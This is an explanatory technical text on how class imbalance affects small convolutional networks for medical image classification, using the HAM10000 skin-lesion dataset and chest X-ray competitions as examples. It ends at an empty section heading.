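# Safety and Assurance of Small Convolutional Networks for Medical Image Classification When Classes Are Highly Imbalanced

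## Rare classes in medical image data

Medical image classification assigns a picture of the body, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole, to one of several diagnoses. For most of the past 15 years, the usual tool has been the convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled pictures which visual patterns go with which diagnosis. The diagnoses almost never have equal numbers of pictures. A dataset may hold thousands of images of one finding and a few dozen of another, and a network tends to learn the scarce finding badly.

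Class imbalance means that some classes have many more training examples than others. It is usually measured by the imbalance ratio, which is the number of training examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. A rare class is a diagnosis with few training examples, however common it is among patients. Imbalance becomes a safety problem when missing a rare class harms patients, because a classifier can then score well on average while performing poorly for the patients who most need it to be right.

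### From picture to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue brightness. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called the feature map. One filter may produce large sums along vertical edges and another along outlines, as Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) illustrate in *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction for radiologists. A typical filter is three pixels wide and three high, so for a colour picture it has 27 weights, nine for each colour, usually plus one constant. The layer applies the same numbers at every position, which keeps the network small and lets the filter detect its pattern anywhere in the picture.

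Between convolutions, a function sets negative sums to zero, and pooling layers shrink the feature maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. Later filters take earlier feature maps as input, so they respond to combinations of edges and textures across a wider patch of skin or lung. ResNet-50, one of the networks that Zhuang, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained in *Class Attention to Regions of Lesion for Imbalanced Medical Image Recognition*, has 2,048 feature maps of seven by seven numbers after its last convolution. Averaging each map leaves 2,048 numbers that describe the picture, and a final layer computes one weighted sum of those numbers per diagnosis. For seven diagnoses, the layer needs 14,336 weights and seven constants.

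Each of these final sums is a logit, a raw score that can be negative or larger than one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

where $o_j$ is the logit of class $j$. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Read them as scores for melanoma, mole and dermatofibroma (a small benign skin growth). The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, their sum is 13.09 after rounding, and the probabilities come out at 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The network's answer is "mole". The three numbers behave arithmetically like probabilities, but that alone does not mean that 69% of such lesions really are moles. Agreement of that kind is calibration, and only a comparison with observed outcomes can establish it.

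Training needs a measure of error, and for classification the common choice is cross-entropy loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the lesion above is a mole, the loss is 0.37. If it is a dermatofibroma, the loss is 2.30, about six times as large. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is simply the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. For a true mole that gives 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, so a step against the gradient raises the mole logit and lowers the other two. An algorithm named backpropagation carries the correction back through the layers to every filter, and gradient descent changes each weight $w$ by a small step,

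$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The program repeats this over small batches of images, many thousands of times. Developers keep a validation set aside for choosing settings, and a test set, ideally used once, for judging the finished network.

"Small" means up to about 30 million parameters, that is, learned weights and constants. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, lists ready-trained models with their sizes in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*:

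| Network | Parameters (millions) | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 2.83 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 1.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.09 |
| ViT-L/16 (a large transformer, for contrast) | 304.3 | 61.55 |

These counts include a final layer for the 1,000 everyday categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection used to pretrain the models. Replacing it with a layer for seven diagnoses removes about two million parameters from ResNet-50. At four bytes per parameter, MobileNetV2 takes up about 14 megabytes, which a phone can easily store. Parameter count is a poor guide to speed. SqueezeNet has half as many parameters as MobileNetV3-Small but needs more than ten times as much arithmetic.

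### HAM10000

A phone classifier that sorts pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses is a convenient example because its training data are public and their origin is unusually well documented. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) released the 10,015 images in *The HAM10000 dataset*. Some came from one doctor's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, and the rest from the dermatology department at Vienna's medical university. The images are dermatoscopic, meaning they were taken through a magnifying instrument with its own light, held against the skin, so a phone needs a matching lens attachment to take comparable ones. The review *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* still describes the dataset as popular for telling several diagnoses apart, and as highly imbalanced.

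| Diagnosis | Nature | Images | Share | From Queensland | From Vienna's mole-monitoring programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole (melanocytic nevus) | benign | 6,705 | 66.9% | 803 | 3,720 |
| Melanoma | cancer | 1,113 | 11.1% | 342 | 24 |
| Benign keratosis | benign | 1,099 | 11.0% | 490 | 124 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | cancer | 514 | 5.1% | 296 | 2 |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | early or precursor cancer | 327 | 3.3% | 295 | 0 |
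| Vascular lesion | benign | 142 | 1.4% | 3 | 54 |
| Dermatofibroma | benign | 115 | 1.1% | 30 | 30 |

The remaining images come from Vienna's digitised slides and its current image database. The four source series in Tschandl and colleagues' table add up to 6,705 moles and 1,113 melanomas. Two reviews, *Skin Cancer Detection* and *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, swap these two figures, which would make two-thirds of the dataset melanoma. The dataset has fewer lesions than images because some lesions appear in several photographs.

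The imbalance ratio is 6,705 divided by 115, or about 58. A program that ignores the picture and always answers "mole" is right on 6,705 of these 10,015 images, an accuracy of 67%. But it misses all 1,113 melanomas, all 514 basal cell carcinomas, and all 327 lesions that are early cancers or may become cancers. Accuracy weights every image equally, so it depends mostly on the largest class.

### The confusion matrix

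A confusion matrix shows which diagnoses a classifier mistakes for which others, which accuracy does not show. It has one row for each true diagnosis and one column for each answer, and each cell holds a count of images. For seven diagnoses it has 49 cells, with the correct answers along the diagonal. The program that always answers "mole" fills one column and leaves the other six empty. It also matters which wrong answer the classifier gives. A patient whose melanoma is labeled as a mole may not be sent to a doctor, whereas the label basal cell carcinoma would still lead to a visit, though with the wrong urgency.

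For a single condition the table shrinks to two rows and two columns. Take 1,000 lesions with the same share of melanoma as HAM10000, and an invented classifier that flags suspected melanomas for review:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 89 (true positives) | 22 (false negatives) | 111 |
| Anything else | 89 (false positives) | 800 (true negatives) | 889 |
| Total | 178 | 822 | 1,000 |

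Strictly these are counts of lesions, and clinical studies often count patients. The definitions are the same either way:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of those with the condition whom the classifier flags: 89 of 111, or 80%.
- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is one minus sensitivity: 22 of 111, or 20%.
- Specificity is the share of those without the condition whom it leaves unflagged: 800 of 889, or 90%.
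- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that have the condition: 89 of 178, or 50%.
- Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition: 111 of 1,000, or 11.1%.

This classifier has an accuracy of 889 out of 1,000, the same as a program that never flags anything. The accuracies match because the classifier's 89 false alarms offset the 89 melanomas it finds, but nobody choosing a device for a clinic would treat the two as equal. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the table, so they measure the two kinds of error separately. Positive predictive value uses both rows, so it changes with prevalence even when the classifier stays the same.

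### Rare in the data, rare in patients, dangerous

Writing on imbalance often conflates how few training images a disease has, how few patients have it, and how much harm follows from missing it. Zhuang and colleagues, who worked with the same seven skin diagnoses, refer to the small classes in their data as "rare diseases". *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging* (Zhou, Gao and Huang, 2026) defines a medical dataset as imbalanced if the largest class outnumbers the smallest by more than three to one and misclassifying the small class puts patients at direct clinical risk.

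HAM10000 is an exception because its rarest class, dermatofibroma, is benign, and mistaking one for a mole does the patient almost no harm. Melanoma, which Tschandl and colleagues call the deadliest type of skin cancer, has nearly ten times as many images. Setting priorities by class size alone would therefore put the most emphasis on dermatofibroma, the class that needs it least.

A class's share of the dataset does not show how common the condition is among patients. The vascular lesions include cherry angiomas, small red spots that a great many older adults have, yet the whole class has only 142 images. Actinic keratoses are also common, but make up 3.3% of the dataset. Melanoma makes up 11% of the images overall and 20% of those from Vienna's current database, but only 0.6% of those from the mole-monitoring programme, whose patients are already at high risk. The 0.6% is not a reliable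 estimate of prevalence, because the researchers chose which images to extract. Still, people who photograph an ordinary mole with a phone will presumably have melanoma far less than 11% of the time, so melanoma is over-represented in the training data compared with those users, and it is still the most dangerous diagnosis to miss.

Rare findings on chest X-rays also range from harmless to life-threatening. CXR-LT is a series of public competitions on classifying X-rays when some findings are scarce. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 edition's set of 377,110 images with 45 labels, 19 of them new and rare. The new labels include pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill within hours, and azygos lobe, a harmless variation in anatomy. A method could raise the average score over rare findings by improving on either one.

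In some datasets, the smallest class is also the most dangerous. In 2015 the US screening network EyePACS supplied retinal photographs for a competition on the website Kaggle. About 35,000 were labeled for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. Roughly 25,800 showed no disease. The smallest class, with about 700 images, was the proliferative stage, the most advanced of five grades, which threatens sight and most needs treatment. The imbalance ratio is around 36, lower than in HAM10000.

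### Where the imbalance comes from

Low disease frequency is probably the main reason some classes are rare in retinal screening data. Most people with diabetes who attend screening have healthy retinas, and few have reached the last stage of retinopathy. Zhou and colleagues also begin from low prevalence. Disease frequency explains much less of the class imbalance in HAM10000.

Referral patterns affect which patients are photographed, and so have a large effect on the class counts. The Vienna department is a specialist centre to which other doctors send people at high risk of melanoma, often people with many moles. The Queensland practice offers primary care in a region with intense sun and a high rate of skin cancer. Queensland contributed 295 of the 327 images of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, two conditions that sunlight usually causes. A classifier therefore learns what these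 lesions look like almost entirely from images of sun-damaged Australian skin, taken at one practice with one doctor's instruments.

The collection process then determines which images enter the dataset. More than half of the mole images, 3,720 of 6,705, come from the Vienna monitoring programme, where dermatologists photograph patients' moles at intervals to watch for change. Leaving out that series lowers the imbalance ratio from 58 to 35 and raises the share of melanoma from 11% to 18%, without any change in how common the diseases are. Tschandl and colleagues kept 2,259 of the 36,802 Queensland images that had a matching laboratory report on the removed tissue. Doctors seldom remove harmless red spots, which is a likely reason why only three vascular lesions remained. The dataset also excludes lesions without pigment, which include most actinic keratoses, so this common condition became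 a small class.

Labelling decisions affect the size of a class. Tschandl and colleagues merged three kinds of benign keratosis into one class of 1,099 images because the three are biologically similar and pathologists often report them under one name. They can still look different through a dermatoscope. The standard of proof also differed between diagnoses. A mole could qualify if it had not changed over three visits or a year and a half. Dermatologists do not usually monitor dermatofibromas, so these needed a laboratory report or the independent agreement of two experts. The researchers excluded ambiguous laboratory diagnoses, so the training data lack the borderline cases that clinics find hardest.

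Training labels for chest X-rays usually come from written reports, because having radiologists re-read hundreds of thousands of images is impractical. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin et al., 2026) describes a competition training set of 142,928 images with 30 findings, labelled using tags that the creators of the underlying Spanish dataset had drawn from its radiology reports. If an image's tags did not include a finding, it was labelled "absent". As a result, when a radiologist saw a minor abnormality but did not mention it, the network is trained to treat it as absent. These errors matter most for the rarest findings. The paper classes a finding as very rare if it appears in fewer than 0.1% of images, or about 143 in a set of this size, so a few dozen wrong labels would be a sizeable share of the examples from which the network could learn that finding.

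The choice of labels also limits how rare a class in a dataset can be. Lin and colleagues added a finding to the 2024 competition only after checking that it occurred often enough for a reliable evaluation. This rule is sensible for a competition, but it excludes the rarest findings. They cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, about a hundred times the number of labels in their dataset.

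## How training goes wrong when a class has few examples

Dermatofibroma, the rarest class in HAM10000, has 115 of the 10,015 images. The other 9,900 images also change how the network scores dermatofibromas, because softmax makes the seven class probabilities add up to one, so each training step moves all seven logits. Rare classes are hard to learn partly for this reason and partly because 115 images can show only a little of how a disease looks.

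### Most batches only push the logit down

As before, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the logit of class $j$ is the predicted probability minus the correct answer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j} = p_j - y_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the image shows a dermatofibroma, the derivative at the dermatofibroma logit is $p-1$, a negative number, and a step against the gradient raises the logit. When the image shows anything else, the derivative is $p$, which is positive, and the step lowers the logit.

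An untrained network gives each of the seven diagnoses a probability of roughly one in seven. Summed over the whole dataset, the 115 dermatofibroma images push the dermatofibroma logit up with a total gradient of 115 × 6/7, or about 99. The 9,900 other images push it down with a total gradient of 9,900 × 1/7, or about 1,414, which is about 14 times as large.

Training delivers these pushes in small batches. If a batch holds 32 images drawn at random, the chance that none of them is a dermatofibroma is

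$$\left(1 - \frac{115}{10{,}015}\right)^{32} \approx 0.69$$

One pass through the data takes 313 batches. About 216 of them contain no dermatofibroma, and every image in those batches lowers the dermatofibroma logit. About 80 batches contain exactly one dermatofibroma image, and only about 16 contain two or more. Melanoma has 1,113 images, so 2% of batches have no example of it.

The downward push weakens as the predicted probability falls. Each class has its own constant in the final layer, and the gradient for dermatofibroma's constant reaches zero when the predicted probabilities of dermatofibroma, added up over all training images, equal 115. That is an average of 1.15% per image, the same as the class's share of the dataset. A network can reach this balance by giving every image a probability of 1.15%, before it has learned anything about what a dermatofibroma looks like.

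### Rare classes come last

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2022) describes a network trained on two classes with an imbalance ratio of 60. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), recall rose to 1 for the common class and fell to 0 for the rare one.

Their explanation compares the gradient of the common class's loss with that of the rare class's loss. Let $C$ be the length of the common gradient divided by the length of the rare one, and $\theta$ the angle between them. A small step along the combined gradient lowers the rare class's loss only if

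$$1 + C\cos\theta > 0$$

If the gradients of the common and rare classes are equally long, a small gradient descent step on their combined loss improves the rare class unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the common gradient is 60 times as long, an angle of 91 degrees between them is enough to make the rare class worse. Early in training, the ratio of their lengths, $C$, is roughly proportional to the imbalance ratio, so the network doesn't improve on the rare class until it has learned to classify most of the common images and their gradient has shrunk.

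When Francazi and colleagues rescaled the gradients of the common and rare classes to the same length, the initial drop in performance on the rare class disappeared. After about 200 epochs, the rescaled version had passed the best result ordinary training reached in 3,500. Rescaling worked when each step used the whole dataset but failed with small batches, because the one or two rare images in a batch give a poor estimate of the direction that would help the class as a whole. The random error in that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. Filling each batch with equal numbers of images from every class prevented the drop in all their experiments.

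A small convolutional network learns in the same order. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a three-layer network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10. On the training images, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, rare classes take longer to tell apart than common ones by a factor of the square root of the imbalance ratio. For HAM10000's ratio of 58, that would be between seven and eight times as long, although the model assumes just two class sizes and HAM10000 has seven.

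Developers often stop training once validation accuracy levels off, which is risky because the network learns rare classes later than common ones. A network that gets every dermatofibroma wrong loses only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so accuracy can appear to level off before the network has learned that class.

### A skewed prior and missing diversity

A network can perform poorly on a rare class for two reasons, which call for different remedies. It may have useful features for the class but give it too low a probability, because it has learned the class frequencies of the training data (a skewed prior). Or it may lack the features needed to recognise some forms of the disease, because the training images did not include them.

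The size of the first effect follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a lesion's appearance is 20 times as likely in a dermatofibroma as in a mole, and no other diagnosis is in question. With equal numbers of both in the training data, a well-trained network would give dermatofibroma a probability of 95%. With 58 moles for every dermatofibroma, the odds would fall from 20:1 to about 1:3 and the probability to about 26%, so the network would classify the lesion as a mole. That classification is usually correct on data with the same class frequencies, but it may be wrong for a clinic with other frequencies, or for a disease that is dangerous to miss. The score still reflects the evidence from the lesion's appearance, so developers can correct for the class frequencies after training.

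A small class's lack of variety is harder to measure than its lack of images. The 115 dermatofibroma images show only 73 different lesions, while the mole images show 5,403, so the imbalance ratio is 58 when counting images and 74 when counting lesions. Many dermatofibromas have a pale, scar-like centre with a faint brown network around it, but some do not. If a variant is absent from those 73 lesions, training has not tuned any filter to it. Weighting each dermatofibroma image 58 times as heavily as a mole image gives the two classes equal weight in the loss but adds no new lesions. Pretraining on everyday photographs helps somewhat because edge and texture features carry over. Features learned from other skin lesions also help.

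*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weighting the loss failed to correct for class imbalance in deep networks, and that its effects faded unless training stopped early. One explanation, from Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model, is that a network with enough parameters to fit every training image eventually fits them all whatever the weights are, so the weights mainly change the order in which it fits them.

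One way to measure how much of the accuracy lost on a rare class can be recovered is to freeze the network's filters and retrain only the final layer with the classes in balance. Any accuracy this recovers had been lost because of the prior or the final layer. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) concerns how much rare-class accuracy is already latent in a network's features. A simpler check is to rank held-out images by their dermatofibroma score. If the true dermatofibromas rank near the top with probabilities of 10% or 20%, the prior is probably the problem. If some of them rank in the middle among ordinary moles, the network probably has no feature that fits them. With so few held-out cases, either check gives only a rough answer.

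### Minority collapse

Severe imbalance can also damage the final layer itself. The weights that this layer holds for one class are its classifier vector. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what happens to these vectors after long training. They replaced everything below the final layer with freely adjustable features and asked which vectors $w_k$ and features $h_{k,i}$ minimise the loss:

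$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} L(W h_{k,i},\, y_k)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|w_k\|^2 \le E_W,\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i \|h_{k,i}\|^2 \le E_H$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $N$ is the total number of images. The two limits stand in for weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. When all classes are the same size, the best solution spreads the vectors as far apart as possible, with equal angles between them. For seven classes, each angle is just under 100 degrees.

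With two class sizes, the common classes dominate the summed loss, so the best solution uses the available space to separate them. As the imbalance ratio rises, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together. At a finite ratio they become identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. All the rare classes then have the same logit for any given image. In a skin classifier, if the class for actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease collapsed onto dermatofibroma, an early cancer and a harmless growth would get the same score on every image.

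Fang and colleagues then found the effect in real networks, VGG and ResNet, trained on small pictures of clothes and everyday objects. The angles between the rare classes shrank to zero once the ratio was large enough. They also held the rare classes at five or six images each and added images to the common ones. At a ratio of 1,000, test accuracy on the rare classes got worse, even though their training images had not changed. Collecting more pictures of moles may therefore reduce accuracy on the other diagnoses.

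HAM10000's ratio of 58 is far below 1,000, so full collapse seems unlikely with ordinary settings. Strong weight decay and a larger proportion of common classes both lower the threshold. Rare classes also start to crowd together well before collapse. Fang and colleagues found smaller angles between rare classes than between common ones even below the threshold.

*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Hong and Ling worked out the exact threshold for datasets with two class sizes. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) describes the same collapse in contrastive learning, a training method that pulls the features of similar images together. In its example, one class has 2,700 samples and two others have 300 in total.

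Li and colleagues also proved that averaging the loss within each class and then across classes restores the evenly spread arrangement. Their theorem requires only that every class has at least one image. It would hold for a dataset with a single dermatofibroma, although no one would expect a network to learn to recognise other patients' dermatofibromas from one image. The theorem describes how a network arranges its training images at the minimum of the loss, so it addresses the crowding of classes but not the lack of diversity among a rare class's images.

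### Memorised images and accidental clues

A network with several million parameters can fit 115 images without learning much about dermatofibromas, by relying on details peculiar to each photograph, such as the outline of one lesion or the position of a hair. Over 100 epochs, each image is used 100 times, with random changes such as flips and crops. Once the predicted probability $p$ of the correct class is close to 1, the derivative $p-1$ is close to zero and the image contributes almost nothing more to training. The loss on that image is then close to zero whether the network relies on a feature that works on other patients or one that only identifies this photograph.

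Memorising is easy to mistake for learning when photographs of the same lesion end up in both the training and test data. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that HAM10000's 10,015 images show 7,470 lesions, 1,956 of which appear in two or more images. DermaMNIST, a popular version of HAM10000 with smaller images, was split by image, so 641 lesions had photographs in both the training and test sets. Abhishek and colleagues also found 18 pairs of photographs that showed the same lesion under different lesion numbers, so even a split by lesion number can put the same lesion in both sets.

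A network may learn details that are not part of the lesion. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies a diagnosis in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as a ruler in the picture or the tint of one camera. Shortcuts are more likely to arise by chance in small classes. If photographs have 1,000 properties unrelated to the disease, each present in half of all pictures, then on average about one of them will be present in all 10 patients of a 10-patient class. In a class with 100 patients, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible.

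Other shortcuts come from how a dataset was assembled, and HAM10000 probably contains some. Of the 3,954 images that Tschandl and colleagues took from the MoleMax camera system used in Vienna's monitoring programme, 94% show moles and 0.6% show melanomas. Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease make up 13% of the Queensland images but only 0.4% of the Viennese ones. Tschandl and colleagues cropped the images to a common format and corrected obvious colour casts, but the sites used different instruments, some with polarised light and some without. A network that can detect the instrument can use it to make a good guess at the diagnosis. In a clinic that photographs every patient with one camera, the instrument gives no clue to the diagnosis, and if that camera is a MoleMax, a melanoma could get a falsely reassuring score.

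It is sometimes hard to tell a shortcut from a legitimate clue. The Queensland patients often had severely sun-damaged skin, which makes actinic keratosis more likely, so a doctor would also take it into account. But a network that depends on the surrounding sun damage could miss the lesion on undamaged skin.

Abhishek and colleagues cite evidence of this behavior from an analysis by Vega and colleagues of a monkeypox image collection that several published studies had used. The collection contained medically irrelevant pictures, and networks trained on it did not necessarily rely on features of the disease. Giving a rare class extra weight does not help here, because it increases the influence of both the lesion and the unrelated features that happen to appear with it.

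### Wrong labels count for more

The same rate of labelling mistakes does much more damage in a small class. Suppose 1% of HAM10000's mole images were wrongly labelled and the mistakes fell evenly on the other six diagnoses. Each would gain about 11 wrong images. Those images would make up 1% of the melanoma class but 9% of the dermatofibroma class. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since people confuse lesions that look alike.

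The true rate of label errors in HAM10000 is unknown. Pathologists confirmed the labels for 53.3% of the images, and excluding ambiguous laboratory reports should have limited mistakes. Label errors are common enough to matter in other datasets. Abhishek and colleagues cite an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used image, text and audio datasets.

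Cross-entropy makes wrong labels in a rare class more harmful late in training. Suppose a mole is mislabelled "dermatofibroma", and the network correctly gives dermatofibroma a probability of 0.01. The gradient at the dermatofibroma logit is −0.99. A genuine dermatofibroma that the network already recognises with a probability of 0.90 contributes only −0.10, so the mislabelled mole contributes about as much gradient as ten such correctly labelled images. The opposite mistake is also harmful, because a dermatofibroma labelled "mole" trains the network to lower the dermatofibroma logit in response to features that should raise it.

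Methods that give more weight to rare or difficult images tend to amplify these effects. *Disentangling Hardness from Noise* (2026), a study of satellite and aerial images, argues that methods relying only on class frequency or the network's scores cannot tell a difficult image from a bad one, and often overfit. The argument seems at least as strong for medical images, where an unusual case of a rare disease can look just like a labelling mistake.

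### How far frequency explains performance

Group averages suggest that performance falls as training images become scarcer, though scarcity is not the only cause of poor performance. In the 2026 chest X-ray competition, Dong and colleagues grouped findings by frequency, counting those in more than 10% of images as common. Performance fell steadily from common to very rare findings, and every team did substantially worse on rare findings than on common ones.

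Part of a gap in scores between common and rare findings can come from the metric. Lin and colleagues compared frequency groups in the 2024 competition by average precision, which is lower for a rare finding even if the network separates it from everything else equally well. A group average also hides how much the findings within the group differ.

The relationship is looser when findings are considered individually. In *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a large model trained on abdominal CT scans and their written reports. For each of 30 findings, they compared the number of positive training scans with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The correlation for the baseline model was 0.35, so a linear fit accounts for about 12% of the variation in F1 between findings.

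The analysis covers only 30 findings, and Patsatzi and colleagues call it descriptive. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.35 runs from about zero to 0.63. All 30 findings are fairly common, and a narrow range of frequencies tends to weaken a correlation, so the result is compatible with the steep fall that Dong and colleagues saw between common and very rare diseases. Patsatzi and colleagues also tested a far larger model than a phone classifier, and they did not train it specifically on those 30 labels.

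The same study has some evidence that data quality may matter. Patsatzi and colleagues selected the 4,500 pairs of scans and reports that most resembled a high-quality reference set. A model trained on these pairs matched the baseline's F1 score with less than a third of the data. The correlation between its F1 score for each finding and how often that finding appeared in training was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with 30 findings. The selection also raised the share of several rare findings, so the effect of better examples is hard to separate from that of more even classes. However, when the researchers balanced the diseases in the reference set, the average F1 score of the ten rarest findings fell by 8% to 10%.

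A model's performance can also differ greatly from one rare finding to another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*, tested a large vision-language model on chest X-rays and reported the area under the curve, or AUC, for four rare classes. AUC is the chance that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it, so random guessing gives 50%. The best of the four reached 91.4% and infiltration only 56.1%. AUC does not depend on how common a finding is in the test set, so differences in frequency there cannot explain the spread. Chance may account for part of it, since rare findings have few test images.

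The researchers suggest that infiltration scored badly because it looks like other conditions, such as pneumonia. The word "infiltration" is also used loosely, and radiologists probably apply it inconsistently.

### What else makes a class hard

Studies of everyday photographs suggest the same. According to *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025), two earlier studies found that networks classified some rare classes more accurately than common ones. *Divide, Weight, and Route* (2025) shows that classes of similar size can have quite different levels of uncertainty, and criticises weighting by frequency for treating rarity and difficulty as the same thing.

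*Beyond Static Costs* (2026) measures how difficult each class is by the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. On a ten-class photograph collection with an imbalance ratio of 50, entropy during training had a rank correlation of −0.94 with final accuracy. Airplanes and cars were easy to classify, while dogs and horses were hard. The paper presents difficulty as independent of class frequency, but the usual way of making that collection imbalanced leaves airplanes and cars with the most images, so these examples do not establish that independence. A network will also naturally make more mistakes on classes where its predictions are uncertain, so entropy is useful for finding the hard classes early but does not explain why they are hard.

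In Francazi and colleagues' analysis, a class's difficulty affects training through the size of its gradients. The condition on the two gradients depends on class sizes only through the ratio of the gradients' lengths. A class whose images produce large gradients because they are hard can therefore crowd out another class of the same size. Late in training, the ratio may have little to do with how many images each class has.

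Resemblance to a common class is probably the main source of difficulty for the skin classifier. Vascular lesions have only 142 images, but blood colours them instead of the brown pigment melanin, so a network may need few examples to learn their red or purple patches. Melanoma has nearly eight times as many images but is likely to be harder to learn. More than half of the mole images came from the Vienna monitoring programme, where dermatologists mostly follow atypical moles, the ones that look most like melanoma. Training on each of those moles lowers the melanoma logit for features that early melanomas share.

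## What the small size of the network changes

The evidence only weakly supports the idea that small networks overfit less, though developers with few images often choose a small network for this reason. They argue that a network with fewer weights has less room to memorise its training images, so it should depend less on details that new patients do not share. If so, a network small enough to run on a phone would be the safer choice for the classes with the fewest examples.

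### Capacity

A network's capacity is the range of patterns it can fit. With a final layer for seven diagnoses, MobileNetV2 has about 2.2 million parameters, or roughly 220 for each image in HAM10000 and 19,000 for each of the 115 dermatofibroma images. ResNet-50 has about ten times as many parameters, but MobileNetV2 already has ample capacity to memorise the dermatofibroma images.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of one convolutional design, EfficientNet-B0 (5.3 million parameters) and EfficientNet-B4 (19.5 million), 50 times each on five kinds of medical image. On breast ultrasound, with only 546 training images, the larger network averaged 89.1% accuracy and the smaller one 84.7%. The larger network also led by 4.4 points on retinal scans, and the two were within a point on the other three kinds of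 image. Overall accuracy does not show how well either network classified rare classes, but these results give no sign that scarce data hurt the larger network more.

A large network can also fail to learn the rare classes. On HAM10000, *A pruned and parameter-efficient Xception framework for skin cancer classification* reports an accuracy of 84.7% for Xception, which has 20.9 million parameters, and 68.5% for VGG16, which has 14.7 million. VGG16's precision was 47.2% and its F1 score 55.8%. A program that labels every image "mole" would get almost exactly those figures on a test set with 68.5% moles, if the precision and F1 averages weight each class by its size. VGG16 had therefore probably learned almost nothing about the other six diagnoses.

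### Starting from everyday photographs

Most developers use transfer learning. They take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its final layer, and continue training on medical images. The best-known test of the value of this method, *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), compared standard ImageNet designs with plain networks of four or five convolution layers, using two collections of about 200,000 images each.

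On retinal photographs, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% with pretraining. The smallest plain network, with 1.1 million parameters, reached 95.8% with or without pretraining. The gap is small but not trivial, because the smallest network ranked a diseased eye below a healthy one about a quarter more often than the pretrained ResNet-50. On chest X-rays, the small networks led for some of the five conditions and trailed for others.

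Raghu and colleagues then cut the retinal training set to 5,000 images. Trained from random weights, ResNet-50 had an AUC of 92.2% and a plain network with 8.5 million parameters had 93.6%, which is consistent with the overfitting argument. When both networks were pretrained, as developers normally do, ResNet-50 did better, with 94.6% against 93.9%.

The experiments did not test a rare class, because the retinal score only separated eyes that needed referral from those that did not, which grouped the scarce proliferative stage with milder disease. Raghu and colleagues also found that pretrained features survived mainly in the lowest layers. *Transfer Learning for Retinal Vascular Disease Detection* (2022) summarises a later study, with networks of 24 to 380 million parameters and up to 300 million pretraining images, in which the benefit of transfer depended on both a larger network and a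 larger pretraining collection. A phone classifier can be pretrained on the larger collection, but its network has to stay small.

### Against transformers

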